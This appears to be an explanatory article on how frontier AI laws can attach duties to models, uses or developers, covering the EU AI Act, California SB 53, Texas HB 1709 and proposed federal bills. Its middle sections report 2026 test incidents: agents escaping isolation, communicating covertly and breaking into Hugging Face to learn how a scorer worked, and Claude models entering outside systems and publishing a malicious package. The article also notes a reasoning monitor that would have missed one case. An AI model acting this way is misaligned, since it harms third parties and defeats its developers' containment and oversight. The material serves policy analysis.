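# Regulating frontier AI models themselves rather than their uses: how legal duties on capabilities, safeguards and test results can be written

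## What it means to regulate a model rather than its uses

Frontier AI regulation is the branch of technology law that deals with the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most law about a technology governs what people do with it. A fraud statute, for example, applies equally to someone who cheats by letter, telephone or chatbot. A law on frontier models can instead attach duties to the model itself, meaning what it can do, how its developer has protected it and how it performed in tests. Those duties can begin during training and can cover a model that customers never use.

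### From training run to release

A model in this sense is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

Developers set those numbers in stages, starting with pretraining. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text and code, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper by researchers at AI companies, universities and think tanks, note that this simple task produces surprisingly broad abilities. Training can take several months, and developers commonly save copies partway through to check progress.

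In post-training, the next stage, developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring attempts. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that post-training used about 1 per cent of the training compute budget when compute thresholds first appeared in policy, and 10 to 20 per cent by 2025, after OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make its o1 model reason at length before answering. The change matters to lawmakers because large pretraining runs had been easy to monitor. As Caputo (2025) explains, a regulator who tracked the resources going into them could see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict the results.

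Developers test a model both during and after training. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. During this period, the developer's staff often already use the model to write code or run experiments. Anderljung and colleagues point out that this early use makes it harder to distinguish developing a model from deploying it. A company might even keep a model in-house permanently and sell only what it invents with the model's help.

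A developer can release a model through a chat product or an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model that stays on machines the developer controls. It can instead publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Even a model offered through an API keeps changing, because customers fine-tune it and connect it to new tools.

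### Model, system, deployment, developer

An explanatory recital of the EU AI Act treats models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems themselves, because they need further parts such as a user interface. So a system is one or more models together with the software, tools and filters through which they act. European Commission guidance also classes AI agents as systems, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and some form of interface. The boundary between models and systems is not always clear, however. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that regulators give model providers and system providers different obligations, while much of the vocabulary comes from earlier kinds of machine learning and fits today's language models badly.

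Deployment means putting a model to use, either externally, for customers or the public, or internally, within the developer. Statutes often define it more narrowly. Under California's SB 53, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless it does so mainly for development or evaluation. A company could therefore use a model throughout its own offices without deploying it under the act, though the act has separate provisions on internal use. The EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which underlies *Recital 100*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

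The developer is the company that trains the model. Many state bills use "deployer" to mean a business that uses an AI tool, such as a bank with a customer-service bot. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, considered SB 53 novel because its requirements fall on developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rather than on the businesses that use their products.

"Frontier" is the least precise of these terms. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on how to define it, distinguish models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above some level of risk. The second group would eventually include many old models. Each law defines "frontier" differently.

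### One risk under four kinds of law

Suppose a legislature worries that someone with no scientific training will use AI to make a biological weapon. It could regulate the model, the system, the use or the developer.

A law that regulates the model itself would require the developer to assess how much the model could help someone carry out an attack, and the developer's duties would depend on the result. In an example from Anderljung and colleagues, a developer could release an assistant that helps create vaccines but can also predict which variants of a pathogen would escape vaccine immunity, provided it had strong guardrails. The developer should not release the assistant if it could, unaided, design a new pathogen capable of causing a COVID-scale pandemic and order its manufacture. Both rules would apply even if nobody had attempted an attack.

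The same weights can be more or less dangerous depending on the tools and safeguards around them, and a law aimed at the system regulates those tools and safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave a language model internet access, the ability to run code, hardware documentation and remote control of an automated laboratory. The researchers reported that in some cases the model would outline viable methods for making illegal drugs and chemical weapons and act on them. A system-level rule might require a filter on answers about pathogens, or identity checks before anyone connects a model to laboratory equipment.

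A law aimed at use regulates the person and the material. The US Federal Select Agent Program does this for certain dangerous organisms and toxins. Most people who possess, use or transfer them must register with the government, follow handling rules and submit to inspections, and the programme screens who may have access. These duties are the same whether the person learned the technique from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. Screening by DNA-synthesis companies, which Anderljung and colleagues also recommend, can block an attack at another point outside the model.

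The remaining target for regulation is the company that develops the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a firm with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent with no dangerous non-public data on biological threats, and the other is much weaker but has some of that data. The serious risk comes from the two working together, so an inspector who examined only one could miss it. Rules on the company would cover how it combines its models, whom it hires, how it guards its research secrets and who inside it can stop a risky project.

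### The trigger and the duty

These targets can appear in a statute's trigger, which is the fact that brings a model or a company under the law, and in its duty, which is what the law then requires. Separating the two, as Ball and Ramakrishnan do, clears up much of the confusion about "model-based" regulation, because a law can take its trigger from one target and its duty from another.

SB 53 sets its thresholds by both the computation used to train a model and the developer's revenue. A company becomes a "frontier developer" by training, or starting to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the company and its affiliates also took in more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to AGORA's text of the act, the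 framework must describe the company's internal governance, how it secures unreleased model weights, and how it handles risks from its own use of its models. The company must also send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, by default every three months.

Other combinations are possible, as these examples from enacted law, a bill and a proposal show:

| Trigger | Duty | Where it appears |
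|---|---|---|
| Model: more than 10^26 training operations | Model: publish a report by the time a new model is released | SB 53, every frontier developer |
| Model and developer: the same compute test plus $500 million in revenue | Developer: publish and follow a company-wide safety framework | SB 53, large frontier developers |
| Developer: more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research | Model: keep a current public document on how each public model should behave | Ball and Ramakrishnan, as an illustration |
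| Developer: the same spending test | Developer: appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board | Ball and Ramakrishnan, as an option they do not endorse |
| Use: AI in decisions on jobs, loans or insurance | Users, distributors and developers: write impact assessments and risk plans | Texas HB 1709, a 2025 bill |

Separating the trigger from the duty also explains why lawmakers accept crude triggers. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes training compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. But the trigger only has to determine who must run tests, and those tests can then measure the dangerous capability directly.

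### Capabilities, safeguards and test results

A capability is something a model can do when someone makes a competent attempt to get the model to do it. A propensity is what the model tends to do without being pushed. The US executive order of October 2023 treated capability separately from safeguards. Its main definition covered models that could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to make biological and other weapons, and LawAI notes that a model still met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from using those abilities.

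Facts about deployment, such as how many people use a model, in which industries and for what purposes, can change quickly while the model's weights stay the same. Legislators sometimes mix these with facts about the model itself. For example, the European Commission's criteria for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk include the number of users alongside the parameter count and benchmark scores.

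What a model can do also depends on more than its weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that reasoning models do better on many tasks with more time to think, and Anderljung and colleagues compare a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools she has. A statute that refers to what a model "can" do is therefore ambiguous unless it, or a regulator, specifies which tools the model has, how much computing time it gets and how much effort the tester puts in.

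A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance of harm, such as training a model to refuse requests about pathogens, filtering its answers, or using locks and access controls to protect its weights from theft. Developers choose their safeguards but often have to discover a model's capabilities, so a law can require a safeguard directly. Some safeguards depend on how people access the model. For example, an answer filter on the developer's servers does nothing about a copy of the weights running elsewhere. Protecting the weights, however, matters before any release. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the weights of its LLaMA language model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

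An evaluation result records what happened in a test and is evidence about a capability or a safeguard. The quality of that evidence depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Anderljung and colleagues mention that asking a language model to reason step by step can improve its performance significantly, so a low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers made too little effort. The nearest equivalent on the deployment side is an incident report, which records something that has already gone wrong. Much of the appeal of test results is that a regulator can have them before release, but models sometimes behave differently in testing and in use.

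### From a white paper to state law

In a July 2023 white paper, Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models (general models that people can adapt to many tasks) that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They chose "could" because many of the precautions they wanted come before anyone knows what a model can do. They argued that regulating uses is not enough because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a model in wide circulation, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. On this view, rules for identifiable users in a few safety-critical sectors would miss criminals outside those sectors.

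They proposed a process for writing safety standards, reporting duties that would let governments see what developers were building, and enforcement ranging from voluntary certification to licences for deployment and possibly for development. The first standards would have developers assess dangerous capabilities and controllability, bring in outside experts, base release decisions on the assessed risk, and reassess when new information emerged. They reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and conceded that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a regulation. After their workshops, Toner and Fist similarly judged that reporting duties were ready for legislation but that mandatory assessments were premature while no agreed set of tests existed.

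Governments still moved quickly. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 imposed reporting requirements on companies developing powerful "dual-use foundation models". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The EU AI Act of 2024 created a category of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which covers models with "high impact capabilities", and it presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations have them. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans and reasonable care to avoid mass-casualty harms, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then convened a working group, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) recounts. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which is less sweeping. New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial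 Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three state laws. Legislators have thus taken up the white paper's proposals on visibility more readily than those for binding standards. ARI, a group that campaigns for stricter rules, objects in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no law yet requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk.

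The Great American AI Act, a congressional discussion draft from June 2026, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, while leaving rules on deployment to the states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* raises the difficulty of determining where development ends and deployment begins. If Congress passed the draft, where that line is drawn could determine whether a state's rule is overridden.

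## Deciding whether the law should address the model, its uses or its developer

In 2026 several models did real damage while their developers were still testing them. Those incidents are relevant to the first choice in drafting a frontier AI law, which is whether to attach duties to the model, its users or its developer.

The argument for model-level duties has four premises. Some severe harms can occur before a model is released, or even if it never is. Users cannot see or repair dangerous properties that form during training. A few developers are easier to supervise than millions of users. And nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. All four premises face serious objections, and some of them support a law on developers just as well as a law on models.

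### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents through ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity test tasks. The agents ran on several models, and the one most involved in what followed was an unreleased internal model. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers. Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible. They still tried to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. The attack ended on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off their access.

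METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had good evidence about what the agents did. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. But their agreement with OpenAI left out much of what a regulator would want to know, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach went, and what happened in earlier training incidents.

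OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. The company later found a fourth case, from January 2026, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, according to its alignment assessment of September 2026.

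The four cases involved seven runs and four models. In each, the model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. When Anthropic contacted the affected organisations in July, the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions one further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported from its own testing, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had deliberately given it internet access.

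*It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) concludes that the law has to cover testing and development, because the procedures failed before any third party had access to the models. Existing law only partly covers such harm, although *AI regulation* (Neely, 2026), a short post by a business adviser, argues that computer misuse, negligence and disclosure law need no amendment for AI. Breaking into a company's servers is unlawful whatever tool is used, but offences of unauthorised access generally require a person who meant to gain it, and there is no sign that anyone at OpenAI or Anthropic did. A negligence claim requires a victim who knows about the damage, and at least two of Anthropic's victims learned of it from Anthropic.

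A new law on uses would have added little, because the only users were the developers and their testing partners. They were testing how well a model can hack, which most proposals for frontier regulation encourage.

A law on models would also have missed these cases if its duties, such as a requirement to use filters, began at release. Anthropic had run the models without the filters it puts on released products, to measure their full ability. It says those filters would have blocked the behaviour. A duty that began earlier could have required the developer to test how readily a model does harm in pursuit of a task. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 case, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against about 30 per cent for two newer models. However, Anthropic built that test after the incidents, and its audits before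 release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

A law regulating the developer would have come closest to addressing the immediate cause of the incidents. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The same outside partner built all of those environments, so a useful duty would have to cover contractors as well as the developer's own staff. Isolation alone would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents broke out of an environment the company had tried to seal. MacCarthy and Beier fault OpenAI for leaving the agents unmonitored, and add that a sufficiently capable model might escape from the best test environment anyone can now build.

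In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had decided that the models were also partly at fault, because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued the task recklessly. A law that addressed only test procedures would have fit the July diagnosis but left out the model behavior that Anthropic identified in September.

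### What users cannot see

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that some of the most worrying risks, such as a model that deceives people, are "baked into" the model during training, before anyone uses it. Users generally cannot detect these properties and may be the victims, so it makes little sense to give them the duty of preventing a model from blackmailing or defrauding its users.

The Mythos 5 case suggests how hard detection can be. Anthropic tested an automated monitor that reads a model's written reasoning and found that it would have missed the incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as a simulation. A business that buys access to a model usually has less information than that monitor had.

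But developers cannot see these properties reliably either. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that users are badly placed to see these properties, but doubt that the law can rely much on what developers know. They argue that a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to establish during training and may not be settled until training ends. They also warn that if a law applied only to models with known dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for them.

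Even so, developers can investigate in ways that their customers cannot. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether its actions changed. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, compared several generations of models, and found that adding certain training environments reduced the biased reasoning. This supports a legal duty to investigate and report, but gives much weaker support to a duty to certify that a model is safe, since the company with the best access did not foresee the problem.

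### A few developers or millions of users

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier, each spending hundreds of millions or billions of dollars on its systems. The users and uses of these systems are too many to list. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, whose testimony is on openparliament.ca, said that nobody could count the applications of a tool like ChatGPT, and compared regulating them one by one to a losing game of "whac-a-mole". The witness made this argument only about the more extreme risks.

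Opponents reply that developers are convenient to regulate because there are few of them, but that this doesn't make them responsible for misuse. Willison (2024) quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who argues that the creator of a model can't guarantee that nobody will misuse it, just as the developer of a web browser or word processor can't. He adds that if the law made creators liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose tools. a16z, a venture capital firm that has a stake in the outcome because it invests in AI start-ups, compares a model to a hammer. It argues that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with a hammer, and that no separate body of law dictates how to make hammers.

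This is a good argument against making developers answer for everything their users do. It is weaker against a duty to test a model, report the results and protect the weights, because a developer can do these things without predicting what any particular user will do. The hammer comparison is also flawed because a developer, unlike a hammer manufacturer, has to run experiments to find out what its product can do. American law also controls who may hold some very dangerous things, such as the pathogens in the Select Agent Program, before anyone has misused them.

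The premise holds only while few companies can build dangerous models. If many could, supervising them would become more like supervising users.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Since a developer cannot take back published weights, any duty meant to prevent harm from them has to come before publication.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that a release is not dangerous just because it is permanent. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue for assessing marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and other technology. They cite joint work with other researchers, which found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities but substantial risk in creating non-consensual intimate images. They add that if the best defences against misuse lie outside the model,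 it may not matter much whether the weights are open or closed.

Narayanan and Kapoor's cybersecurity finding dates from March 2024, well before a group of AI agents could break into a technology company, and a legislature should not rely on it now. Their method, an evidence-based comparison for each type of misuse, has lasted better. For open weights, that evidence can affect the decision to publish only if somebody produces it beforehand. They also acknowledge that a developer who keeps a model closed can monitor requests and later identify malicious users, an option the developer gives up by publishing the weights. Because nobody can recall published weights, a legislature has a strong reason to require an assessment before release, but it would still have to decide what result should prevent release.

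### The case for regulating uses

The magazine IEEE Spectrum published the opposing position in February 2026 under the headline *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. The position dates back to at least 2022, when Engler complained in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* that European lawmakers had "tunnel vision" about general-purpose models and were neglecting how organisations deploy AI in high-risk settings. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends that lawmakers look at the whole chain of events leading to a harm, and use technical proxies such as computing power sparingly.

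Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the model may be the wrong place to intervene. They point out that a phishing email is an ordinary email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Similarly, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist asks are about biology in general, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of not helping. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be placed where attacks reach their targets. Email scanners and lists of known malicious sites, for example, work equally well whether a person or a model wrote the message.

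The argument is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents. They also exempt content that is harmful in any context, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The incidents of 2026 fall largely outside the argument, because no malicious user was hiding the context from the model. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024) that some measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment, so a blanket rule either way is unhelpful.

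Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations also support one kind of model-level duty, the independent evaluation of a model's capabilities. They want red teaming, in which testers play the part of attackers, to give society early warning of what criminals could do with the latest models. They want third parties to lead it because a developer that finds its model useful for hacking, and cannot prevent that use, would have been better off not knowing. Their argument is therefore strongest against laws that rely on a model's refusals, and does little to undermine laws that require someone to measure what a model can do.

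The argument against regulating models themselves had its greatest political effect when Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, which would have regulated models above certain levels of training compute and cost. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous, so a law focused on the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and instead applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

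These reasons support different conclusions. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the natural remedy is to find a better way of choosing which models to cover, not to stop regulating models. Only the complaint about high-risk environments is an argument for regulating uses, and it applies better to loan decisions than to biological weapons, which can be made outside settings such as hospitals and banks. Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted". This makes it easier to understand why he later signed SB 53, which also has a compute threshold.

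### A use-based law and a job advertisement

In *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Dean Ball agrees with another writer that laws on the uses of AI may sound friendlier to markets than laws on models, but often cover far more activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is Texas HB 1709. They say a small business that advertises a job on social media might have to write an impact assessment and a risk management plan, because the platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement and so affects who gets the chance to apply. They think the same could conceivably apply to an employer who used a language model to help write the job description.

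The text of the bill, Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, does not support the example as they tell it, because it exempts small businesses. For a large employer the answer depends on several definitions:

- A "consequential decision" is one with a material, legal or similarly significant effect on a consumer's access to certain things, including "an employment opportunity". Choosing who sees a job advertisement could qualify.
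- A system is "high-risk" if it is a "substantial factor" in such a decision. It must be something the decision-maker considers, be likely to alter the outcome, and weigh more heavily than any other factor. The platform's algorithm probably passes if the decision is who sees the advertisement, and probably fails if the decision is whom to hire.
- A "consumer" is a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, and the term excludes anyone acting in an employment context. If that excluded job applicants, the bill's reference to employment would do almost nothing, so a court might well hesitate to read it that way.

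A large employer's lawyer could not safely dismiss the risk. The job description example is much weaker, since a drafting tool would rarely outweigh every other factor in a decision about someone's employment. The list of exemptions helps little in either case. It includes calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers, but only when they are not a substantial factor in a consequential decision, in which case they would not be high-risk anyway.

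The bill would have required a covered employer to complete an impact assessment every year, and another within 90 days of any substantial modification to the system. The employer would also have needed a risk management policy, and would have had to tell each affected consumer about the system, its purpose and the factors in the decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that such duties would discourage companies from adopting AI, or lead senior managers to centralise decisions about it, even though a general-purpose technology spreads best through experiments by many people.

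Texas did not pass the bill in this form. Its sponsors reintroduced the act in March 2025 as HB 149, which superseded HB 1709, according to Digital Policy Alert. AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025) says the act was enacted on 22 June 2025 and lists its contents as including a state AI council, a programme for testing AI systems and disclosures to consumers.

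Some of HB 1709's problems came from its drafting. A law limited to final decisions on loans or insurance claims would avoid the argument about job advertisements, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that impact assessments could be reasonable there. But the bill also shows that a use-based law can be broad without addressing severe risks. Its main duties concerned unlawful discrimination, so they could have covered a recruitment campaign but would not have applied to a model that broke into another company during a test. To cover that sort of event, legislators would have to foresee it and list it as a use. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can do this for a technology that may create new kinds of activity.

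### The case for regulating developers

Writing before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that the law's trigger, and much of its content, should concern the company. Their reason is that some serious risks do not come from any single model, and inspecting a model would not reveal them. A developer might guard an important algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it and trains its own powerful models. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or it could quietly abolish the internal body that was supposed to prevent such failures.

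Some risks also come from many models working together. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models running in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less computing power to train. The Hugging Face attack has since provided some support for their doubt. METR found that the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone, partly because some gave up their own tasks to gather information for the group. An evaluation of one agent working alone would have missed what the group could do.

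Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks. Financial regulators supervise the institution, since a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators approve individual products, which take years to develop and do not usually become more dangerous after they leave the factory. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bank is the better comparison because frontier models change quickly and their safety depends on what the company keeps doing. Fortune (2026) carried a related argument in May for continuous safety management instead of one-off certification, on the ground that nobody can predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when the system was certified.

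The sample wording would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one, on "covered artificial intelligence research and development". This means work intended to train advanced models on large and varied data, with the "express or foreseeable aim" of wide-ranging abilities comparable to or beyond human cognition. A spending test avoids the problems of counting training compute, and legislators would not need to update it as often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. It would also exclude start-ups that spend less than the threshold. A company could still dispute what it "plans" to spend and what its research foreseeably aims at.

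Some duties are also easier to write when the law targets the company. A statute could require the company to disclose at regular intervals any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or using. The law would then not have to define what counts as a "new model", as it would if it required a report for each one. It could also require the company to report major decisions between those disclosures.

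A company might try to avoid the rules by dividing its research among subsidiaries that each spend less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before. Under banking law, regulators check whether companies are under common control. Labour law can treat linked businesses as a single enterprise, and corporate law sometimes lets a court look behind a company to its owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious because there are so few firms at the frontier. That seems right for a company that splits itself only on paper, but it is less clear for separate companies that share research or computing power under a contract.

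Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that dangerous models may come from smaller firms. This is close to Newsom's worry about smaller models, but large companies can make small models too. A spending trigger would cover a small model from a large company, which a compute threshold might miss. Neither would cover a small model from a small company. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if the ability to help make biological weapons spread to many developers behind the frontier, regulating the largest companies would still be necessary but might not be adequate, and they have no very good answer for the rest. A second set of rules for smaller firms would work only while there were few enough to supervise. Restrictions on possessing powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan are more confident about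 investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who had built the model.

### Matching the target to the risk

The best target depends on who can find the danger and who can still do something about it.

| Risk | Most suitable target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI tool discriminates in lending or hiring | Use | The lender or employer controls the decision and knows its context |
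| Criminals send phishing emails | Use, with defences outside the model | The harmful part is a link that the model does not see |
| A model about to become open-weight could help someone make a biological weapon | Model, before publication | Nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards |
| A model does harm in order to complete a task | Model and developer | The developer can measure and retrain the model, and contain it in the meantime |
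| A model enters outside systems during a test | Developer and its contractors | They control the test environment and can monitor it |
| An outsider steals research secrets, or an employee sabotages safety systems | Developer | The failure is in the company's security or staffing |
| A small firm builds a highly dangerous model | Model, with stronger defences elsewhere | A spending threshold would miss the firm |

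No single target suits every row, so a legislature worried about several of these risks will need a mixed design. One option, which SB 53 already takes for large developers, is to have a fact about a model trigger regulation of the whole company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this a sensible intermediate step. This design still has the difficulties of counting compute, but once a company is covered, its duties can extend to projects and models that would not meet the threshold themselves.

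Another option is to require tests of the model and use the results to strengthen defences outside it. Suppose independent testers find that a new model can carry out an entire phishing campaign, from choosing victims to taking over their accounts. The developer may be unable to prevent this reliably without making the model useless for ordinary email, but email providers and banks could improve their own defences before the model becomes widely available. This would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of where defences belong, and those with early access to the model would still have a duty to find the danger.

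A law could reach small firms by covering any company that either spends above a certain amount or has a model that clearly shows a highly dangerous capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a capability trigger might be reasonable but urge caution, because experts still disagree about which capabilities matter and what evidence would prove them. A capability trigger would also bring back the incentive not to test, since a small firm that never tested its model would have no dangerous result to report. A government body or an independent tester could examine the model instead, but if the firm had already published the weights, the result would come too late to stop people from using the copies they had downloaded.

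## What current laws and bills require

Four enacted laws impose duties on developers of frontier AI models: the EU AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The most detailed federal proposal in the United States is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026.

The EU act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their models. The state laws rely on a safety framework, a policy that each developer writes and must publish and follow. The FRONTIER Act also relies on a framework, but it adds federal minimum requirements, outside audits and a power to halt a dangerous model.

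| Law or bill | Who has the heaviest duties | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 training operations | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report on new models, report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
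| New York RAISE Act, as amended | The same two tests as SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reports | Signed on 6 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Developers above 10^26 operations that also pass revenue and spending tests | Framework, yearly audit, incident reports, and licensed verifiers for the largest companies | House bill, introduced on 23 July 2026 |
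| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers, among others | A wider package from which the FRONTIER Act came | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | Developers above 10^26 operations | Take part in federal testing before release | Senate bill, introduced in September 2025 |

### The European Union

In the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the European Commission can add models that don't meet the compute test to the systemic-risk category, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

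Under Article 52, a provider has two weeks to notify the Commission after a model meets the compute test, or after the provider learns that it will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The provider may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has some basic duties, whatever the risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. For models with systemic risk, Article 55 adds four further duties:

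- **Evaluation.** The provider must test the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", according to the text in RGPD's *Article 55*. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The duty concerns the model.
- **Risk reduction.** The provider must assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from the model's development, its release or its use. This duty concerns the model, the developer's conduct and the release.
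- **Incident reports.** The provider must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay. This concerns the developer's conduct.
- **Security.** The provider must protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on to an adequate level, which again concerns the developer's conduct.

Article 55 does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. A provider can show compliance by following an approved code of practice, and the Commission says most of the relevant companies have signed the existing one. Under the article, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor an official European standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". So the duty is firm, but what it requires in practice depends on documents outside the statute and on the Commission's judgement.

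The duties began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the European market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office can now request information, demand access to a model for testing, issue fines, and require providers to reduce risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Providers do not need the office's approval before releasing a model, so it can intervene only after a release or when it already knows of a problem.

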